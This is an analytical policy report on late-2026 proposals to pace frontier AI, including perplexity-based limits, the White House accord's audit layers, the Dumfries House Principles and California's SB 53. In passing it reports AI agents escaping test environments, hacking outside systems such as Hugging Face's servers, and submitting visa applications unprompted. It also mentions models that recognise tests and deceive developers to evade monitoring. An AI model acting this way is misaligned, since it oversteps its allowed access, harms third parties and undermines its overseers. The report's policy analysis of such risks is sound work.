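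All of this was good news, but companies could say most of it with little consequence if they didn't follow through. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of their intentions because people a company does not employ would see its secrets and any promises it had broken.

### Who objected

Some technology executives bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to ABC News, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. His refusal matters more than one missing signature on a declaration would, because Meta could take its rivals' customers by building frontier models while they wait, which would give them less reason to wait.

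President Trump also objected, and his administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. This was a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, which needed the government's help. But the White House announced an accord with six companies later that month.

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial racing made serious harm more likely, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would suit Anthropic well because it was ahead.

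The proposal could still be right despite that motive. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and government involvement, both of which would take some decisions away from him. Karpf's objection is stronger against limits that the companies negotiate among themselves, because they could choose limits that don't restrict anything they planned to do.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI took up the question of what to limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures on how well its models predict text and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared measures was more urgent.

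*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Developers would agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. None would cross the limit until they reached the milestone. They would then set the next limit, and so on.

Pachocki suggested that one milestone could be a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expected current auditing methods to work less well as models improved, and models to get better at recognising tests.

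Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could surpass humans. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

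One advantage of the proposal over the Seoul commitments is that no company could quietly raise a limit that its rivals shared. But companies cannot break the rule yet, because they have not agreed on its essential terms. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not.

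### Amodei's second essay

On the same day, Amodei published a sequel calling for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from improving themselves entirely on their own, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

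Anthropic began to follow parts of this plan voluntarily. It had already started working with embedded evaluators, and it now promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

A fixed wait of this kind sets a company back most when recursive self-improvement is fastest. If a new model would double the speed of Anthropic's research, the company does 14 days' worth of work at its old speed during the 14-day wait, when it could have done 28. If the model would speed up research by only 10 percent, the company loses less than a day and a half of work. But Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and the wait doesn't limit the speed of research after the fourteenth day.

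The table compares the two companies' positions by early December. Meta has no column because Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How fast AI improves AI, and the pace of frontier progress generally | How capable AI may become relative to people, one step at a time |
| Who measures it | Companies publish measures, and embedded evaluators monitor them | Companies measure their own models by a shared standard |
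| What triggers a slowdown | At Anthropic itself, each new frontier model starts a 14-day wait | A model reaches the agreed limit before monitoring reaches the agreed milestone |
| Who verifies | Embedded evaluators, such as METR | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI; nobody yet for the common limits |
| What to do about China | Seek agreements and keep export controls | Work towards compatible international standards |

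These positions are compatible in principle, since an industry could cap capabilities and also limit how quickly companies approach the cap. The sharper disagreement was over which measure to use.

### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how improbable the actual next token was according to the model, so a lower score is better.

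Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For longer texts, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities and reverse the sign, and they call the result log-perplexity, or loss.

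overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity. The other two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms averaged over tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
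| Middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.69 | 1.99 | 50% |

The differences look small for models so far apart in ability. Pachocki said he did not know what new capabilities to expect in the last range, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which ones would appear where on the scale. This is arguably a reason to limit perplexity, since the limit would also cover abilities nobody has thought of, while testers following a company's safety framework can look only for dangerous abilities they have thought of.

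Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has also remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests became obsolete. Two METR staff members welcomed OpenAI's figures, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around in many possible schemes.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

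First, loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as problem-solving and coding, with feedback on the results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

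OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of its progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to take pretraining only slightly past GPT-4, they could have kept their word and still built most of what followed.

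The limit would have more effect now because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next model, which is internal. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible because OpenAI had little text its models had not already seen in training.

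Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily evade the limit by training a model in a way that worsened its loss but not its useful abilities. Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had assessed the White House commitments, made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a company could easily game it if it tried.

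A cap on any measure gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, so the broader capability tests that Kaplan favours would have the same problem. But those tests use the finished model, which customers pay for. A company that made its product perform badly in tests would also have to hide its real abilities from buyers, or explain the difference. Outsiders usually can't see the raw pretrained model, so embedded evaluators would be more important for a limit on loss.

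The third objection was that a cap on pretraining, though meant to allow more time for safety work, would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that stage more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it had evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

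Kaplan wanted developers to track three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also written of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists disagreed less than it seemed. But they still had not agreed on which measurement would require a company to stop.

### Comparing models from different companies

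Two companies' figures may not be comparable even if neither company games them. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token.

Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same passage and each has a total loss of 120. One divides the passage into 150 tokens and averages 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 200 and averages 0.6. A common limit of 0.7 would stop the second model but not the first. OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this would be easy. For example, dividing the total loss by the number of words instead of tokens would give both models the same score. Companies would also have to agree on the test text, since a model trained mostly on computer code would do better on a passage of code than on a novel.

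*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 51 percent, out of two choices, is right every time and has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the correct token 99 percent three times out of four and 30 percent the fourth time is wrong on a quarter of the tokens, but has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.36. This matters more for deciding which of two rivals has to stop than for tracking one company's models over time.

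### Limiting research instead of models

Stein-Perlman objected mainly to any limit based on a model's capabilities, however they were measured. A company that had reached the limit could go on discovering better training methods, and its next model could be much more capable once the limit rose. A rival country might also steal those discoveries and force an end to the slowdown. He also saw no good way for developers to show that it was safe to resume. He preferred a cap on computing power or, failing that, a compulsory delay before deployment. Davidmanheim would have started with a halt to all training until companies agreed on rules.

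A cap on computing power would be easier to check. In September, Anthropic had called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But a METR staff member thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using chips more efficiently. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of its use both triple, so freezing computing power would still leave a threefold gain.

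Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are closer to the cause of Amodei's concern than perplexity is, but harder to turn into a limit, since someone has to judge whether an AI system led a piece of research or merely assisted with it. Lorica thinks the share of the work AI does and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

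### Who would check

All these limits would need someone with access to a company's internal data, and an inspection of Anthropic in October gave some idea of how that might work. The evaluators published their main conclusions freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Readers could not check that estimate against the evidence behind it.

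Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason in a race, but it complicates pacing, because the details that would show the public how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals catch up. METR could at least disclose the redactions, as with its review of the Risk Report. An evaluator with such rights could confirm that a company was below an agreed limit without revealing how it trained its models, but the public would have to trust the evaluator. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access alone would not settle every dispute.

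### Words and releases

The companies that called for a slower pace continued to release models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

| Date | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
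| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon |

Capabilities also rose faster than before. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, which combines many tests. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months. Epoch AI judged that the new record was above the earlier trend.

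None of this broke a promise. Amodei had ruled out a halt to training, Altman had said progress would remain rapid, and neither had offered to release fewer models or to stay below a particular score. Readers who took "slow down" to mean fewer launches that autumn had reason to feel misled by the headlines.

Releases are also a poor measure of the danger that worried Amodei most. A company can use a model to build its successor without selling it, so fewer launches could coincide with faster progress inside the company. Large models take time to train and test, so the companies had probably begun work on most of the autumn's models before Amodei's essay appeared. The record score is therefore weak evidence that the endorsements were insincere, though it does show that the problem they described was getting worse while the companies discussed it.

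Decisions about training are more informative. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, and no common limit existed yet, so the pause is weak evidence of whether it would stop at a limit when nothing had gone wrong.

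On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next training run without citing any such incident. Any resulting gap in its releases will not appear until 2027.

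## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026, Dario Amodei and five other technology executives signed a safety pledge with President Trump at the White House, 17 days after Amodei called for frontier AI to slow down. The pledge commits each company to set up internal safety controls and have an outside auditor check them. In December the companies agreed on dates for doing so. On 4 December a British foundation published ten principles on AI, which it had worked out with several of the same companies after a meeting hosted by King Charles. The principles express values but don't require anyone to do anything specific.

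### Four layers of control

The September pledge has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The pledge is one page of text and one page of signatures. It calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

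| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
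| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes faults |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

The words about hacking refer to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar cases.

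If a model under test finds an unguarded route to the internet, the first layer should detect this and cut the model off. The internal team could stage such an escape to test the alarm, and the auditor could check the team's results or stage another. If the alarm fails, the board committee should be told and make sure the company repairs it. But none of the four layers requires the company to stop testing the model while the alarm is being repaired.

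Several layers are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the first three layers independently missed one serious fault in five, only 0.8 percent of faults would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the internal team and the auditor both relied on logs from the first layer, they would miss whatever the logs left out, and as many as 20 percent could get past all three. The auditor therefore needs to run its own tests, which the accord does not clearly require.

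The accord does more than the 2023 White House commitments to establish who checks the companies' work. It does not include the pacing Amodei called for, so a company could have all four layers and still develop models as fast as it liked.

### Who signed and who did not

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown earlier in September, but the accord didn't include one.

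Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and it is unclear why. They are unlikely to object to voluntary pledges in general, because both signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the company texts at Seoul and New Delhi. Nvidia signed despite being better known for its chips than for its models, so the fact that Microsoft and Amazon are better known for selling computing power is not a convincing explanation either. The accord does not cover the models that Microsoft and Amazon build themselves.

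A White House statement of 3 December lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Both are Musk's companies, and the number of signatories is still six. The change could affect the fourth layer, because SpaceX also launches rockets and satellites, and the members of a committee of its board might know little about AI.

### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", a phrase with no settled legal meaning, and that AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. A company that ignored it could still suffer in several ways.

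Its chief executive would have broken a promise made in public, under his own name, alongside the president. Such a promise is harder to disown than a policy on a company website. Employees who care about safety might leave, and business customers might ask why the company had no auditor.

The government could probably do more damage than either. Earlier in 2026 it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which showed that it could restrict a developer without relying on a pledge. A company that embarrassed the president by ignoring the accord might fear something similar. But such pressure depends on the White House's goodwill. An administration could overlook a breach by a favoured company or punish one that had kept its word but annoyed the president.

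Breaking the accord could also have indirect legal consequences. American law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers or investors, so a company that advertised independent audits it never commissioned would risk legal action. Harm caused by a model can lead to lawsuits whether or not the company has signed anything. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident.

Before a company can be penalised, someone must prove a breach. In the two-company game, both companies take care only if the expected penalty is at least 1. If losing the president's favour were a penalty of 10, but there was only a 5 percent chance that anyone could prove a breach, the expected penalty would be 0.5. The auditors could raise that chance if they can see enough and are free to report what they find. Trump did not seem to expect much from outside inspection, telling reporters it was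 "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names among its leaders the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, who is a vice chair. Scott Kupor and the defence undersecretary Emil Michael are also vice chairs.

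The task force acted before holding an official meeting. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that it was responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. The leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not define a delay in that warning or explain what they would do about one.

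At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with both civil and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Gold (2026) first reported this in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

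Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, security breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. Attendees at the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The reporting system could fill a gap in the accord, whose four layers send reports only to people inside the company. But a company that honestly reports 20 incidents looks more dangerous than a rival that reports two, even if the rival has had just as many. The government could reduce this problem by treating late or hidden reports more harshly than the incidents themselves, and the October warning about delay suggests it may try.

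Ferguson's role may also make the companies less nervous about antitrust law. His commission enforces that law and is unlikely to sue them for attending safety meetings its chairman has encouraged, though private plaintiffs still could.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but the task force's leaders met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement. The right-hand column shows what an outsider could use to check each one.

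| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company's word |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company's or the auditor's word |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | None, unless the company publishes them |
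| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | None, unless the company reports on the meeting |

The dates are an improvement because on 1 January anyone will be able to count the published roadmaps, and a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

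The last item is worded more softly. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee meets in March could therefore say that it had aimed for January.

The order of the dates is also a problem. A company can hire its auditor on 31 December and hold its board review on 31 January. As Stan points out, audits have no completion deadline, so the committee could review compliance before the auditor has found anything, and the company would still have met every deadline.

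The accord also lacks an outside standard for auditors to apply. In a financial audit, accountants check a listed company's books against rules that the company did not write, and they publish a dated opinion that any shareholder can read. The accord's minimum standards are "internal", so an auditor could end up checking whether a company follows its own rules, which is an easy test to pass if the rules are weak. The companies' regular meetings might eventually produce common standards, but there is no deadline for that.

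The accord names only one recipient for the auditor's report, the board committee. It does not specify whether the task force, other companies or the public will see any of it, who counts as independent when the company chooses and pays the auditor, or how much the auditor may inspect. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that such terms matter, because METR could tell readers when the company had removed something.

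The accord will probably affect the six companies differently. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to admit outside evaluators before they signed, so hiring an auditor may change little for them but could change more at a company that had made no such promise. Measuring the effect would require a record of what each company was already doing in September, which the companies have not promised to publish.

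### How the Dumfries House Principles came about

The British text began with a private meeting in mid-September at Dumfries House, the Scottish estate where the King's Foundation, a charity founded by King Charles, has its headquarters. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) describes the participants as representatives of civil society, the technology sector and government. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

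The King wanted to know whether the participants could agree on principles to champion together. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises private discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with them in confidential talks. It had also held a preparatory discussion with Chinese participants before the Bletchley Park summit.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and from government, universities, charities and philanthropy. Microsoft and Amazon contributed after staying out of the White House accord. The talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell which company asked for what, or whether earlier drafts were stronger.

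### What the ten principles say

Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, paraphrases the principles, which come to roughly these ten points:

- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- It must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
- Nobody should hold power over the technology without being accountable for it.
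- Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
- It can and should create more fulfilling work.
- It can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

Several of these points are beliefs or hopes, so a company could not breach them. The third comes closest to pacing, but a company could call itself cautious whether it delayed a model for a day or a year.

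The fifth principle could be the basis of a real rule. For example, a company could name the person responsible for each decision to release a frontier model and publish that person's reasons. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to put them into practice. He wanted clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, continued testing and monitoring, and the ability to intervene when something goes wrong.

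The Ditchley Foundation described the principles as "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices", and did not intend them as regulation. It accepted that they could not settle questions such as what form AI will ultimately take. The drafters never attempted an inspection regime, so it would be unfair to criticise the principles for lacking one. But some of the coverage could easily have led readers to expect more. The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), for example, has a headline about heading off AI's "existential risks".

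### A text without signatories

Some coverage also implied that companies had signed the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes them as values that powerful AI companies "have put their names to". But according to Faisal, the principles have no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers only to people who contributed to them, and OpenAI's George Osborne said the company welcomed them.

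The difference matters if someone later accuses a company of acting against the principles. A signatory has accepted the whole text, but a company whose employee took part in the talks could reply that it had disagreed with a particular point. Thesis9 is right that people could quote the principles back at the companies, but the accusation would be stronger if each company had endorsed the text in its own name.

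The King's reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December was a symbolic show of unity, like the group photograph in New Delhi. Bringing competitors together with ministers and critics may still have been useful, particularly if they go on to discuss harder issues. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the King considered responsible AI development an "even more acute" issue than when he first convened the companies.

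In 2027 Britain will preside over the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. It could use the presidency to seek support for the principles from the countries whose companies build most frontier models. Many governments have already issued declarations about AI, including the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), so another general statement would add little. A common form for reporting serious incidents would be more useful, and governments could adopt it without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. But the G20 works by consensus, and the New Delhi Declaration shows how mild a text may have to be for both the United States and China to accept it.

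### The five questions

| Question | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Partly. It names four layers, but companies set their own minimum standards | No. They state values and aims |
| Dated? | Yes, since 3 December, except for the end of the audits | No |
| Checkable? | Partly. Roadmaps will be public, but audit reports need not be | Hardly. They prescribe almost no particular conduct |
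| Costly? | Staff, auditors' fees and some loss of secrecy | Nothing beyond the time spent on the talks |
| After a breach? | No stated penalty, though the government could apply pressure | Nothing, except that critics could quote them |

The accord does better than the Dumfries House Principles on every question. In September it would have scored a plain "no" for dates, but it had improved by December. A company could comply with the Principles without doing anything new, whereas an accord signatory without an outside auditor must at least find one by the end of the year.

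### The cases for and against the accord

Supporters can point to the accord's speed. The companies signed it less than three weeks after Amodei's essay and are due to have minimum standards in place about four months after signing. Congress was at an impasse over AI, and opponents blocked a Senate AI bill on the day of the signing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. A voluntary text is easier to update than a law, and the companies added dates in a single meeting.

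The libertarian Cato Institute has argued for this approach more directly than any other think tank. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its analyst Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. The accord allows for later laws or regulations based on its measures. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who disagree about slowing down, both called it a start. But Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished achievement, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Trump continued to oppose new federal safety laws.

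Critics object that breaching the accord has no consequences. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that the only way to reduce the risks was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". The accord does little to change those dynamics, since it sets no penalty for a company that skimps on its controls to get ahead.

It may even be impossible to say when a company is in breach. Suppose an auditor reports in June that a company's alarms missed three of ten staged escapes. The company replies that it is working on the problem and keeps training its next model. The accord requires it to fix the fault but sets no deadline, so the company could give the same reply in December.

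On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the staff who run the controls report to an independent board committee, which would make it harder for executives to keep such warnings to themselves. The committee would still have to be willing to overrule the executives, which might delay a release.

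The supporters are right that an imperfect audit in January is better than a law Congress may never pass. That is a reason to have the accord, but it doesn't answer the objection about breaches. The task force could partly address that objection before its 120 days run out by asking each company to name its auditor, set an end date for the first audit and publish a summary of the findings. None of this would need legislation, and the companies have already shown they will accept dates when the government asks.

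## 2025 to 2027: pledges that became law and pledges that took its place

California can now fine large AI developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, a kind of document that companies first wrote voluntarily. This is the best evidence that pledges help bring about laws. The main evidence that they delay laws is that Senate Republicans blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord. The Californian evidence is stronger because lawmakers there built on the companies' frameworks, while little besides the date connects the accord to the blocked bill.

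### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a pledge becomes enforceable in four steps:

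1. The company publishes a framework on its website. It must describe, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased model weights.
2. The company must then do what the framework commits it to. It can change the framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.
3. It publishes a report with each new frontier model, and it tells California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
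4. If the company fails in any of this, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Examples in the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* include failing to publish or update the framework and failing to report an incident.

Suppose a company's framework promises that it will finish testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and the company then releases a model while the tests are still running. The Seoul commitments state no penalty for breaking this promise, while California law makes it a violation. Publicly claiming to have followed the framework would be a second violation, unless the company made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But if the company had changed "will finish" to "aims to finish" before the release and published its reasons,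 it would probably have broken no rule.

SB 53 therefore holds companies to standards they write themselves, which gives them a reason to write weaker ones. They can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The reasons it gave were about rivals, so only the timing suggests that the law influenced the decision.

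In an early dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI told Fortune that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A court would have to interpret that wording before it could decide whether OpenAI had followed the framework.

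### What lawmakers cut from the bill

The final amendments to SB 53 made it less strict. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. The state now receives confidential summaries of these assessments instead.

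Another amendment narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This could exclude the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers but apparently injured nobody. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, one of the most serious incidents the industry has disclosed.

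The 15-day deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so it does nothing to make companies detect incidents sooner. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

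The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
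| Safety framework | Published | Published | Given to the EU's AI Office; a public summary only where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

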